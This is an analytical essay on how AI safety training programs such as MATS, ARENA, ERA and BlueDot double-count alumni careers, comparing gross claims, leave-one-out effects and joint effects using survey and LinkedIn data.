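# Credit attribution when AI safety researchers attend several training programs

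## The programs researchers pass through, and what it means to credit one of them

AI safety is technical research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Few universities offer a degree in it. Many people therefore enter the field through a series of short training programs, such as a reading group, then some weeks of intensive coding, then a few months of research under a mentor. Nonprofits, student groups and AI companies run these programs, and philanthropic donors pay for many of them. Most programs publish some account of what their alumni went on to do.

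Credit attribution means working out how much each program contributed to an alumnus's later career. This is hard even when someone attends only one program, since a keen applicant may have been heading for the field anyway. It is harder when someone attends several, because each organization can list the same career as its own result.

### From reading group to lab fellowship

Researchers usually start in a university reading group, where students meet over a term to discuss assigned texts on the risks of AI. The nonprofit Kairos (2026) supports more than 100 organizers of such groups each semester through its Pathfinder program, up from 15. Kairos said in an earlier hiring notice that there were nearly 100 groups worldwide. People with no group nearby can take an online course from BlueDot Impact, where a facilitator leads a small class through a similar syllabus.

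ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp for people who can already program. Participants build and train small language models, learn to inspect their internals, and write tests of model behaviour. ARENA (2026) scheduled its ninth round in London for October 5 to November 6, 2026, with about 30 places and an optional first week. The program covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend.

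Research programs come next, and two of them fit around a job or a degree. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs beginners with experienced mentors for three months of remote work. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects, most needing 5 to 20 hours a week. Kairos, which now runs SPAR, expects to accept well over 500 mentees in the current round, out of 6,000 applications. AI Safety Camp is also remote and lasts about three months, but its participants work in teams. AI Safety Camp (2025) asked applicants for the eleventh edition, in early 2026, to join a group working on a project that the organizers had already selected. The teams meet weekly, and the camp encourages those that get on well to continue after the program ends.

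MATS is a full-time, paid research fellowship in Berkeley and London whose stated purpose is to train the next generation of AI safety researchers and founders. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest so far. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got one. MATS (2026) counts 631 alumni in total.

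AI companies also run fellowships, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which give outside researchers money and mentoring for some months of safety research. These programs are less distinct from MATS than they look. Fellows in one large MATS group choose among projects pitched by researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research, and MATS says that people in this group often end up working at those organizations. So a fellow's eventual employer sometimes helps train them.

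Not everyone attends the programs in this order. According to ARENA, eight of the 26 people who finished its eighth round, in June 2026, came from AI safety work or other fellowships. AI Safety Camp accepts a completed MATS fellowship as sufficient research experience for project leads, so a person can attend MATS, the more selective program, before AI Safety Camp.

### One researcher, three placements

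Ruth is a hypothetical physics student. A friend takes her to the AI safety reading group at their university, and she comes away thinking that the subject matters more than her thesis. After graduating she gets into a bootcamp. She finishes a project there that gets her into a mentored research fellowship. Her mentor writes a paper with her and recommends her to a safety organization, which hires her.

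Then the three programs write their annual reports. The reading group's organizer tells its funder that one former member now works full-time in AI safety. The bootcamp and the fellowship each report one alumna in a safety job. All three statements are true, but adding them up counts Ruth's one job as three placements.

Some researchers attend several programs. ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge, England, which ERA (2026) describes as ten weeks of paid, in-person research. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a researcher who had already completed MATS and LASR, a research program in London, and who was teaching BlueDot courses on the side. Another fellow had run a student AI safety committee and then attended ARENA and MARS, a mentored program for students. If either of them takes a safety job next, three programs can each accurately report the placement.

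Some programs count entry to the next program as a success. ARENA's call for applicants lists MATS, LASR and the Pivotal fellowship among the places its alumni have gone, ahead of employers. An ARENA graduate who went on to MATS before 2026 and now works in AI safety or security therefore counts as a success for ARENA, and is also among the 75% of pre-2026 alumni whom MATS reports as working in the field.

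### Four quantities

An *outcome* is the later result that programs want credit for, such as a safety job, a paper or a new organization. In Ruth's case, the outcome is her job, and choosing a different one would change how credit is divided. If the outcome were her paper, the mentor's part would look large and the reading group's remote. If it were her decision to leave physics, the reading group might deserve most of the credit.

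A program's *gross claim* is its count of alumni with the outcome, including those who would have achieved it anyway. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page makes a gross claim by listing more than two dozen former fellows with their present employers. Such a count can be far from the program's effect. In the report on its eighth round, ARENA writes that six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the last day, and that all six had their offers before the bootcamp began. Without the detail about timing, readers couldn't tell that a gross claim would include six people the bootcamp did nothing to get hired, though it may have made them better at the work.

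A program's *leave-one-out effect*, also called its counterfactual impact, is the outcome with all programs minus the outcome if that program alone had not existed. To find it for Ruth's bootcamp, one works out whether she would still have ended up in the job with only the reading group and the fellowship.

That is easier to state than to do, partly because one could remove either Ruth's place on the bootcamp or the bootcamp itself. If the bootcamp had run but turned Ruth down, she could have studied alone, since ARENA puts its course materials online and hosts a chat group for people working through them. On average, participants in the eighth round guessed that learning the content unsupervised would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, against five on the course. On that estimate, Ruth loses some weeks and still gets the job. But one participant told ARENA that speed was beside the point,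 and that the course had supplied the structure and motivation for the learning to happen at all. If Ruth is like that participant, she doesn't get the job without her place on the course. If the bootcamp had never existed, its online exercises wouldn't exist either, for Ruth or for anyone who used them without attending. The leave-one-out effect concerns this second case, while a survey of participants mostly measures the first.

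The gross claim sets an upper limit for a program's own alumni, since a bootcamp cannot have put more of them into safety jobs than the number who hold such jobs. The bootcamp may also have helped people who never attended, and an alumni list will miss them.

The *joint effect* is the outcome with all programs minus the outcome if none of them had existed. This removes Ruth's three programs and also the ones she would have tried instead. If she would then have stayed in physics, the joint effect is the whole job. If she would have read about AI risk in the news, written to a researcher and been hired a little later, the programs together made no difference to whether she got the job, though three of them truthfully list her.

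The leave-one-out effects generally don't add up to the joint effect, and their sum can be too high or too low. Suppose each of the three steps was indispensable, so that without the reading group Ruth never hears of the field, without the bootcamp she fails the fellowship's entrance test, and without the fellowship nobody hires her. Each program then has a leave-one-out effect of one job, and the sum is three jobs. That is the same wrong total as the gross claims, even though every program has subtracted what would have happened anyway. Now suppose each step was replaceable, because Ruth could have taken an online course instead of the reading group, studied on her own instead of attending the bootcamp, and joined a rival fellowship. Each leave-one-out effect is then zero, and so is their sum. But without any of the programs, Ruth might still be a physicist, in which case their joint effect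 is one job.

### Who wants the credit, and for what

The most obvious reason programs care about credit is money. Kairos recently raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. When it announced the grant, Kairos said a "shallow retrospective" had found around 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs, and that for a very large fraction of them, Kairos had been the "primary mediator" of their path into the field.

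Kairos explains in a footnote that it reached this result by having an AI agent search for alumni in safety jobs and staff check each case by hand. It concedes that it is harder to be sure what these people would have done otherwise, but gives reasons to think the effect was large: its programs reach people early, many of the alumni had attended no other organization's programs, and it surveys participants before and after.

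These reasons carry some weight, but less than the phrase "primary mediator" suggests. The count is of people, so someone who went through both a Kairos-supported university group and SPAR should appear in it once. This prevents double counting within Kairos, but MATS or ARENA may still list the same person. No other program can claim credit for people who attended only Kairos programs, but those people might have entered the field anyway. "Primary mediator" is also none of the four quantities above. A reading group could have been the largest single influence on Ruth and still have a leave-one-out effect of zero, if an online course would have brought her into the field a month later.

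Applicants use these numbers as well. MATS displays the 75% figure prominently on its application page. But a placement rate is a poor guide for someone choosing between offers from two programs, since mentors pick the strongest applicants they can get and some of them would have done well anywhere. The applicant needs to know how much a place at each program would help someone like them, given the other offer, and that effect could be large at a program with a modest placement rate.

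A funder may have either of two questions in mind, and they call for different quantities.

The *accounting question* is what all the programs achieved together, or their joint effect. A donor needs the answer to decide whether training programs as a whole have been worth the money. The joint effect counts each person once and excludes those who would have arrived without any program. Adding up gross claims is wrong because it counts Ruth three times and subtracts nobody.

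The *funding question* is what one more or one fewer program would change. For an existing program, the answer is the leave-one-out effect. For a proposed one, the funder compares outcomes with and without it, given the programs that already exist. The answer depends on those other programs. If Ruth could easily have replaced the bootcamp, closing it loses the funder nothing in her case, even if it is on her CV. But suppose the funder reviews the bootcamp and the fellowship separately, finds that she could have managed without either one alone, and closes both. Each finding assumed that the other program would stay open, so Ruth may not manage with both closed.

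Most grants determine how large a program is. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, and its new funding will pay for more growth. Its funders therefore need to know how much the additional mentees gain, which can differ from the average mentee's gain. The last people admitted may have weaker applications, but they may also have had fewer alternatives, in which case a place could make more difference to them than to the strongest mentees.

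The effect of one program is easily confused with the effect of all of them together. If programs can stand in for one another, each may have a small leave-one-out effect even though losing all of them would be a large loss, so small individual effects don't show that training programs achieve little. A large joint effect also isn't a reason to give any particular program more money.

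## How many fellows attend more than one program

Ruth's case matters only if many real careers look like hers. The best evidence comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (2026), for which Christopher Clay went through 647 people's LinkedIn profiles by hand and recorded which other fellowships they had done. All were current or former fellows of nine programs that Clay regards as late-stage, meaning a fellow could go straight from them into a job. The nine are MATS, ERA, Pivotal, Apart Labs, the Talos Network, the fellowships of two AI policy institutes (GovAI and IAPS), PIBBSS, which recruits people with PhDs, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. Clay calls the selection somewhat arbitrary.

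In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs, Thomas-Walters (2026) calls Clay's alumni dataset the largest in the field and dates it to January 2024. The year looks like a mistake. Clay probably published his post in January 2026, and it was online by February 12 of that year. A reader of the post compared its 218 MATS profiles with MATS's own total of 446 alumni. MATS now counts 631, an increase of about one and a half cohorts at their present size, so the post can hardly be more than two years old.

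Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship for which Clay listed them, and 72 had done one after. Those two groups add up to 152, so 13 people must be in both and have attended at least three programs. The table gives his percentages for the five largest programs, starting with the one whose fellows most often went on to another.

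| Program | Went on to another fellowship | Had done one before | Either or both | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 20.2% | 9.5% | 29.8% | 84 |
| Talos | 19.4% | 17.7% | 32.3% | 62 |
| Pivotal | 14.9% | 11.9% | 25.4% | 67 |
| GovAI | 10.2% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 118 |
| MATS | 6.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% | 218 |
| All nine programs | 11.1% | 12.4% | 21.5% | 647 |

### From people to claims

The nine lists add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than the total of 647. Clay doesn't explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that some people are on two lists and he counted them once in the total. Eighteen is far fewer than the 139 people with a second fellowship, so most of them did it either at a program outside the nine, such as SPAR, or at one of the nine whose list missed them.

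Clay does not estimate how many claims these people generate, but his totals allow a rough calculation. If every program counts all its alumni, the 508 people who attended one program generate one claim each, and the 139 who attended more generate at least two each. That makes at least 786 claims for 647 people, or about 1.2 per person. Adding a third claim for each of the 13 people who attended three programs brings the total to 799, which is still about 1.2 per person.

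The same calculation works for jobs. Clay found that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. If that rate is the same for people with one fellowship and people with several, about 518 of them have safety jobs, but the programs could together report about 639. The excess of roughly 120 is double counting. A funder who knew the ratio could correct for it by dividing the reported total by 1.2. The remaining count of about 518 would still be gross, because it would include people who would have worked in safety without the programs.

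The 80% figure is shaky. Clay produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and was "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that about 30 alumni worked outside the safety teams at the companies building the most advanced AI. People who have left the field have less reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profile, so his method probably missed some of them.

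### What LinkedIn leaves out

Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates that they are a third to a half of all alumni. The programs' own totals mostly support him, though those totals are probably a little more recent than his profiles. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, also gives MATS's total as 446, of whom Clay found 218 (49%). Pivotal counts 129 alumni, of whom he found 67 (52%). ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, of whom he found 84 (at most 42%). He found a larger share of Talos alumni, 62 of the 83 (75%) that the program claims in a donation appeal Thomas-Walters quotes.

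With about half the alumni missing, 139 is the minimum number of people whom several programs can claim. The share of alumni who attended several programs could still be too high, because people who list one fellowship on LinkedIn may tend to list all of them, and the missing half could then contain fewer repeat attenders than the half Clay found.

Other gaps do lower the share. Clay notes that fellows are much less likely to post about junior and less competitive programs than about senior ones. A university reading group may not appear on a profile at all. Ruth might well list only her research fellowship and leave out the reading group and the bootcamp. Clay would then have recorded one program for her, although three programs list her. His sample also includes people who were partway through a fellowship and had not yet had a chance to do a later one. These gaps make 1.2 claims per person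 more likely to be too low than too high, though nobody can say by how much.

They also weaken one of Clay's conclusions. He was surprised that only 12.4% of fellows had done a fellowship before, and inferred that the programs mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence. But junior programs are the most likely to come first and to go unmentioned, so many of the fellows who seem to have no earlier fellowship may have come through SPAR or ARENA.

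Application forms would be a better source, since applicants have an incentive to list their earlier programs there. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis of what appear to be MATS's records for its summer 2026 cohort, covers about 2,200 applicants who were asked about earlier programs. A fault in the form swapped two follow-up questions, so people who ticked "research program" were asked about courses and vice versa, which made the lists of specific programs unreliable for most purposes. A companion page, *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, reports that 569 applicants, about 26%, had applied to MATS before, but not how many of them had attended. Nobody has confirmed who wrote either page, so they are best read as a hint of what MATS could find out.

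### Feeder programs

A *feeder program* is one whose participants often go on to another program. ERA fits this description best among the larger programs in Clay's data. Of its 84 fellows, 17 did another fellowship afterwards and only eight had done one before. At MATS, 33 of 218 fellows had done another fellowship before and 15 did one afterwards. Nearly a third of Talos fellows did another fellowship before or after, with many in each direction.

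ERA's figures surprised Clay, who considers it about as prestigious and competitive as most of the other programs. One of his readers was less surprised and said that, as an applicant, they had always seen MATS and GovAI as more senior than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. ERA's result is based on 17 people, and if eight of them had gone straight into jobs, its rate would have been about average.

Clay also counted how many people had moved directly between particular programs, in either direction. For MATS, the strongest links were with SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (nine) and ARENA (seven). In governance, GovAI had equally strong links with ERA (13), IAPS (nine) and Talos (seven), which struck him because GovAI's list is only about half as long as MATS's.

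The governance figures are harder to trust. Only four of the 12 people on the IAPS list had done any other fellowship, so the nine people counted as moving between IAPS and GovAI cannot all be on it. Either at least five of them are missing from the list, or Clay counted some people twice, once from each program's list. Double counting could not have affected the MATS links with SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, because his data has no lists for those three programs.

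Technical AI safety programs encourage people to attend more than one. MATS advises people who want to strengthen an application to join a research program such as SPAR or PIBBSS, or a bootcamp such as ARENA or ML4Good. It also suggests a research degree or independent projects, so none of these programs is compulsory. According to *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, someone who applies to MATS with no other experience has little chance and should be sent to BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR first. MATS in turn supplies applicants to later programs. Constellation, the nonprofit that runs the Astra Fellowship, lists MATS alumni and recent graduates of other fellowships among the junior professionals it wants as applicants.

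This makes a feeder's credit hard to work out. If someone does ERA, then a GovAI fellowship, and then takes a policy job, ERA's contribution to the job may come almost entirely through GovAI. ERA's leave-one-out effect depends on whether GovAI would have admitted this person without ERA, and whether they would have got the job anyway. If they got into GovAI because of ERA, the two programs are *complementary*, meaning that they work better together, or only together. Their leave-one-out effects then add up to more than the one job, as Ruth's did when every step was indispensable.

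Feeders to the same program are often *substitutes*, so losing one changes little. A MATS applicant who needs some research experience can get it from SPAR or from PIBBSS. Closing SPAR alone might barely affect MATS's intake, but closing every feeder could leave MATS choosing among much weaker applicants. Clay's data can't show which situation is more common, because they record the order in which people attended programs, not what would have happened otherwise. He has publicly asked for help with that question.

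Whether a position counts as a program or an outcome also depends on who is counting. Like ARENA, Pivotal lists another program, Anthropic's fellowship, among the places its alumni have gone, next to DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. ERA names four former fellows at GovAI among its alumni working on AI risk. One of them was a research scholar there and has since moved to Microsoft. A funder who treats the scholar post as a job would credit ERA with a placement at GovAI, while one who treats it as further training would credit ERA with a share of the Microsoft job.

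### Doing another fellowship, or the same one again

Clay thought it a little inefficient that more than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, since none of his nine programs is meant to be much more senior than the rest. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, replied that this matched his own finding that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. He didn't think this was particularly bad, and compared it to undergraduates doing several internships in different fields or companies before they graduate.

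Clay's figure is the share of fellows who later did some other program, while Kidd's is the share of a cohort returning to the same one. Returning fellows can distort credit even when no other organization is involved, because a program that adds up its cohorts counts them twice. If MATS's 631 alumni were a sum of cohorts rather than a count of distinct people, about 60 of them would be repeats. The roughly 75% of MATS fellows who continue into the extension phase are not returning fellows, since the extension is part of the same fellowship.

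Kidd's comparison is reasonable up to a point. A second internship can teach a student something the first one couldn't, and a fellow who worked on language model internals in one program might learn a lot from a policy mentor in another. Similarly, one of Clay's readers said that if a fellowship provides mentorship and money to live on during a career change, some people will need three months and others six. Another reader wondered how many people return mainly for the money and might have been better off with a grant.

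*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* takes the opposing view. It lists "fellowship hopping", meaning people moving from fellowship to fellowship when they could be in a useful job, as a leak in the system, though the author is unsure how serious many of the listed leaks are. Nobody in this exchange offers evidence on what the second fellowship did for the people who took it. Kidd runs a program that admits repeat fellows.

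Whether a returning fellow displaces a newcomer depends on whether the program fills its places. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants, and says that similar programs accept 1% to 5%. Even so, Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the published evidence on AI safety hiring in spring 2026, found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. At those programs, a returning fellow who meets the bar uses some of a mentor's time but doesn't displace anyone. Where every place is filled, a returning fellow probably displaces an able applicant who has had no fellowship, and for whom a first one might have made more difference.

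Żurek also expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, but she gives no calculation. Thomas-Walters repeats the estimate. If Żurek added up cohort sizes, she counted places, and the number of people is somewhat lower. Even 2,000 is three times the size of Clay's dataset, which covers several years of fellows. At Clay's rate of 21.5%, between 430 and 540 of the 2026 graduates would do another fellowship at some point in their careers.

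That rate may not hold, because it comes from years when the programs were much smaller. Growth could lower the share by bringing in more people with no earlier fellowship, but it could also raise it. Żurek's review suggests that the field is short of experienced mentors and managers, and less short of junior researchers. Employers without enough senior staff to supervise new people will be choosy about whom they hire, and a graduate who can't yet get a job has a good reason to take another fellowship. Each additional fellowship adds a program that can later claim credit for the graduate's career.

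## What MATS alumni say would have happened without MATS

Clay's profiles can't show what difference any program made, but MATS has tried to assess its own effect by asking its fellows what would have happened without it. Their answers are called *self-reported counterfactuals*, and MATS has published more of them than most programs have. It has no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend to check these answers against.

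### Asking beforehand and asking afterwards

At the start of its winter 2023-24 cohort, MATS asked its 63 scholars what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. About 24% said they would have done alignment research (research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked on something else at a technology company, and 13% would have taken classes. So up to 37% expected to do alignment research that winter without MATS. The share could be lower if some scholars chose both alignment research answers, and MATS's write-up is inconsistent about whether they could give more than one answer.

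None of these four answers involves another training program, but one scholar commented that they would have done the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation ran that same winter. If neither program had existed, they would have continued with PhD research. Some mentors told MATS that they would otherwise have mentored for a different program. If MATS had not run, Astra could have gained both mentors and applicants.

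Those scholars were guessing what MATS would do for them before they had experienced it. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts (winter 2021-22 to summer 2023), and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong. 78% of respondents said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another 10% said MATS had sped up publication by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% thought it had made the work's quality much higher.

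If the 78% is a share of the roughly 49 respondents who had published, about 38 people gave one of the two answers. That is about half of all 72 respondents and a quarter of the roughly 157 alumni MATS contacted. The 78% can't be a share of all 72, because that would be 56 people, more than had published anything.

Combining "possibly" with "probably" is a bigger problem. Someone who sees a one in five chance that the paper wouldn't exist without MATS can truthfully answer "possibly", and then counts as much towards the 78% as someone who is nearly certain. Alumni could also give several answers about one outcome. One alum who had organized two conferences answered that probably no version would have happened otherwise, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. These answers can't all be true, though the person may have given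 all three because they were unsure.

MATS asked a weaker question about jobs. Just over half of the respondents had got past the first round of a hiring process, and MATS asked whether the program had contributed to their progress. Only 8% thought it hadn't. But a reading group and a bootcamp could each ask the same person that question and also get a yes. A program can contribute to someone's application without changing whether they get the job.

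About 30% of respondents said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people that motivated were the most likely to reach the field anyway. She may be right, but people who now know how much they got out of the program would probably give this answer too. When MATS earlier asked some alumni why they would have accepted so little, they mentioned savings, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food.

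MATS also asked whether it had made anything worse. One respondent might have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this was a change for the better. A third attended ARENA after MATS and, if they could do MATS only once, would have preferred to do it after ARENA, when their technical skills were better. The value of MATS to that person depended on whether they did ARENA first, which a question about MATS alone is unlikely to reveal.

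### What else disappears

Respondents can interpret "without MATS" in different ways, and their answers can depend on which alternative they imagine. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Ruth's research fellowship was MATS, and she was certain to get her safety job after attending all three programs. If she imagines that MATS didn't exist and she joined a rival fellowship, she might put her chance of getting the job at 80%. If she imagines applying after only the reading group and the bootcamp, she might say 30%. If she imagines a world with no training programs at all, she might say 10%.

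| What Ruth imagines | Chance of the job | Effect she credits to MATS | Sum if all three programs ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS is gone and she joins another fellowship | 80% | 0.2 jobs | 0.6 jobs |
| MATS is gone and she attends nothing instead | 30% | 0.7 jobs | 2.1 jobs |
| No training program exists | 10% | 0.9 jobs | 2.7 jobs |

For simplicity, the last column assumes that Ruth answers the same way about the reading group and the bootcamp. The programs' joint effect is 0.9 jobs. If she imagines replacing each program, her three answers add up to less than that. If she imagines attending nothing instead, they add up to more than twice the joint effect. If she imagines a world with no programs, each answer equals the joint effect, so the sum is three times too high. A funder could use that last answer to measure what the programs achieved together, but would have to count it once per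 person, no matter how many programs collected it.

The leave-one-out effect of MATS depends on what Ruth would have done without it. If she had a 50% chance of getting into another fellowship, her chance of getting the job without MATS was halfway between 80% and 30%, or 55%, and the leave-one-out effect is 0.45 jobs. MATS could ask Ruth which other programs offered her a place, which she knows even if she doesn't know those odds.

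If MATS had asked Ruth about her job the way it asked alumni about publications, she would have been in the pooled group whichever world she imagined, because a 20% chance of missing out justifies "possibly" and a 70% or 90% chance justifies "probably". The 2023-24 question was better in this respect because it asked what alumni would have done instead. Without being prompted, the scholar who named Astra described both a winter without MATS and a winter without either program. MATS could ask everyone about both cases.

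### Who else could claim Apollo and Timaeus

MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. In the 2024 survey, one alumnus wrote that Apollo, a technical safety organization in London, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, explains on the MATS website that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let several of Apollo's founders follow each other's work and become friendly before committing to anything.

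This is more convincing than a ticked box, because Hobbhahn explains how the effect came about. But it concerns Apollo in particular, and if those people hadn't met, some of them might have founded or joined another organization that did similar work.

It also doesn't follow that MATS alone deserves the credit. Hobbhahn had done a PhD in machine learning and independent alignment research before MATS. His mentor there was Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and Apollo also needed money. If asked whether Apollo would exist without the PhD, without Hubinger or without its first funders, Hobbhahn might well say no each time. Each of them would then have a leave-one-out effect of one whole organization, as would MATS, and the four effects would add up to four organizations, though there is only one Apollo. MATS's own funders could make the same claim. MATS writes in its alumni report that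 it couldn't run its next programs without its donors. If that was also true in winter 2022-23, Apollo would not exist without those donors either.

Each contributor can claim full credit, as with Ruth's three indispensable steps, so asking alumni what would have happened without MATS can't determine what share of the credit belongs to an earlier program, a mentor or a funder.

ARENA (2025) lists engineers at Apollo among its alumni. If Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, neither would those jobs, so MATS could claim credit for them even if the engineers never attended MATS.

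The survey respondent from Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training, was more cautious. They found MATS's influence "very hard to say" and thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed anyway, "but we probably accelerated it by more than a year". Kidd, now the chief executive of MATS, has cited this answer as evidence of the program's impact. But "we" most naturally means the founders of Timaeus. If so, MATS can claim credit for that acceleration only to the extent that the founders wouldn't have done the work without MATS.

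Timaeus's director, Jesse Hoogland, was also one of Hubinger's scholars, so one mentor could claim some credit for both organizations. While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how models change during training and helped organize two conferences, and the research agenda came out of them. The alumni survey also lists two conferences on closely related mathematics as a separate outcome, the one with the contradictory answers. If these are the same conferences, MATS alone has recorded two results from one chain of events.

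### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. The only public results are on the unsigned website, dated May 10, 2026, that also holds the applicant analyses described earlier. Its author had access to five cohorts of MATS application data and to mentors' evaluations of fellows, and recommends changes to how MATS selects its autumn 2026 cohort, so they probably worked at or for MATS. When Kidd responded to the 2026 audit, he cited the 2024 figures and wrote that MATS was still working on an updated impact analysis.

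The 2025 survey had 123 respondents, about 28% of the 446 alumni MATS reported at the time. When respondents named ways MATS had helped them, they mentioned skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and individual support from MATS staff (13). The author's commentary ranks connections and the resume ahead of skills, which is right only if one combines the resume, connections and references, for a total of 75 mentions.

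Another table on the page is harder to defend. It lists 94% of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort as having worked at an AI safety organization and 100% as having worked at a company building the most advanced AI. Unless a company's safety team counts as both, at least one of those figures is wrong.

Some of the help alumni described would have been easier to get from another program than the rest, which matters for dividing credit. They could have learned the skills at ARENA or alone. Any selective fellowship could have given them a good resume line, which may decide which of two applicants gets a job without adding a researcher to the field. A SPAR mentor could have written a reference, though that mentor would probably have been less well known. Survey respondents described how MATS had helped them, but the published results don't show whether they could have got the same help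 elsewhere.

Some people attended more than one cohort, and the author assigns each of them to their latest. That left 106 respondents whose latest cohort was the fourth or later. Counting each person once is sensible, but the rule also credits everything they achieved to their last cohort, including papers they wrote after their first cohort.

This distorts comparisons between cohorts. The page lists cohorts 6.0 and 6.1, and 6.1 appears to be the extension phase of 6.0. After MATS, 83% of the 12 people under 6.1 had received funding, compared with 45% of the 11 under 6.0. The extension may have helped them. But the rule also removes everyone who continued from the 6.0 group, leaving only those who stopped, who may have been weaker candidates for funding from the start.

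If the whole field used this rule, Ruth's fellowship would get all the credit for her job, and the reading group and the bootcamp would get none. The total number of people would be correct, but funders would see few results from programs that mostly prepare people for other programs. They might then close those programs, even though the successful ones get participants from them.

The author treats the survey as an upper bound on MATS's effect, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

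### Months gained as a unit of credit

Kidd has argued that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the sole reason they are hired, although he says it has been for many. On this view, a program's credit should be measured by *acceleration*, or how much sooner it makes an outcome happen that would have happened anyway. Kidd reasons that the strongest applicants would go elsewhere, such as straight into a job, if they had a better option. This is good evidence that fellows expect MATS to be better than their alternatives, but it doesn't show by how much, since a fellow with an offer from Astra would pick MATS even if it looked only slightly better.

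MATS's published figures don't measure the speed-up that Kidd describes. The 10% and 14% in the 2024 survey concern publications, and MATS has not reported how much sooner its alumni began safety jobs. If about 49 people answered the publication question, the two shares are five and seven people. Their papers came out at least 37 months earlier in total, which is modest for four cohorts. That total excludes alumni whose papers wouldn't have existed without MATS.

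The value of starting a few months earlier depends on how much time is left for useful work. Starting a 30-year career six months early lengthens it by less than 2%. But Kidd expects AI to reach human-level general ability within a few years. If the safety work that matters has to happen in the next three years, six months is a sixth of the time available, so speeding someone up by six months is worth a sixth as much as recruiting a new person for the whole period.

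Months seem easier to divide among programs than jobs, because they are divisible. If the reading group gets Ruth into the field a year sooner and the bootcamp cuts a month from her studies, the two together might save her 13 months. But the savings add up only if each program shortens a different part of the path and nothing makes her wait in between. MATS admits people in cohorts. Suppose that Ruth just meets the deadline, that missing either earlier program would have made her a month late, and that the next cohort starts six months later. Missing either one alone would then have delayed her by six months, so their leave-one-out effects add up to 12 months. Missing both would have made her two months late, but she would have joined the same next cohort, so the two programs together saved her only six months.

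One could divide those six months by crediting each program, in the order Ruth attended them, with what it added to the ones before. The reading group then gets nothing, because Ruth would still have missed the deadline without the bootcamp, and the bootcamp gets all six months. The shares add up correctly, but the bootcamp gets everything only because it came second. Giving each program three months also adds up, and seems fairer when neither program would have been enough alone. Both methods require an estimate of how long Ruth would have taken with no programs at all, which MATS's surveys don't collect.

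### How ARENA and BlueDot put the question

ARENA asks participants about learning the content unsupervised, so they know to imagine studying alone, which corresponds to Ruth attending nothing instead. This leaves out the chance that they would have found another bootcamp. The question also measures learning, and a participant who saves about four and a half weeks of study may not start a job any sooner.

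ARENA's latest report is more specific about jobs than most. Six participants were in hiring processes at the end of the eighth round, and ARENA attributes two of these directly to being based at ARENA or at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), the shared office where the bootcamp takes place. The report doesn't separate the bootcamp's effect from the office's. In MATS's 2024 survey, one alumnus credited MATS with getting them into the LISA office, which had led to many more connections. If a conversation there leads to a job, ARENA, MATS and LISA can all claim credit for it.

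BlueDot relied less on people's memories, because it had asked applicants to a 2022 course about their career plans. Two years later, it looked up what they were doing and surveyed them. Of 342 alumni, 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when they applied. Among the 105 newcomers, 20 had expressed no interest in such a career beforehand, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find useful roles sooner and do better in those roles.

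This is a better way to separate recruiting people from speeding them up, because applicants wrote down their plans before the course could influence them. It still doesn't show how to divide credit among several programs, since one of the 85 who went on to MATS could report that MATS had sped them up too. BlueDot, like MATS and ARENA, asked about its own contribution, whereas at least one funder has asked people about many influences at once. The claim about the 20 is also less certain because ChatGPT came out between their applications and the follow-up, and many people who had never thought about AI safety became interested in it without taking a course.

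## The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

MATS, ARENA and BlueDot estimated their own effects, but the organizers of AI Safety Camp hired Arb Research, a small research firm, to estimate the camp's. Arb published its findings in January 2024. Thomas-Walters counts this as the only published outside assessment among the 17 programs in her audit. The camp is hard to assess because it takes people early and its alumni often go through other programs before anyone hires them.

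### From a budget to a cost per researcher

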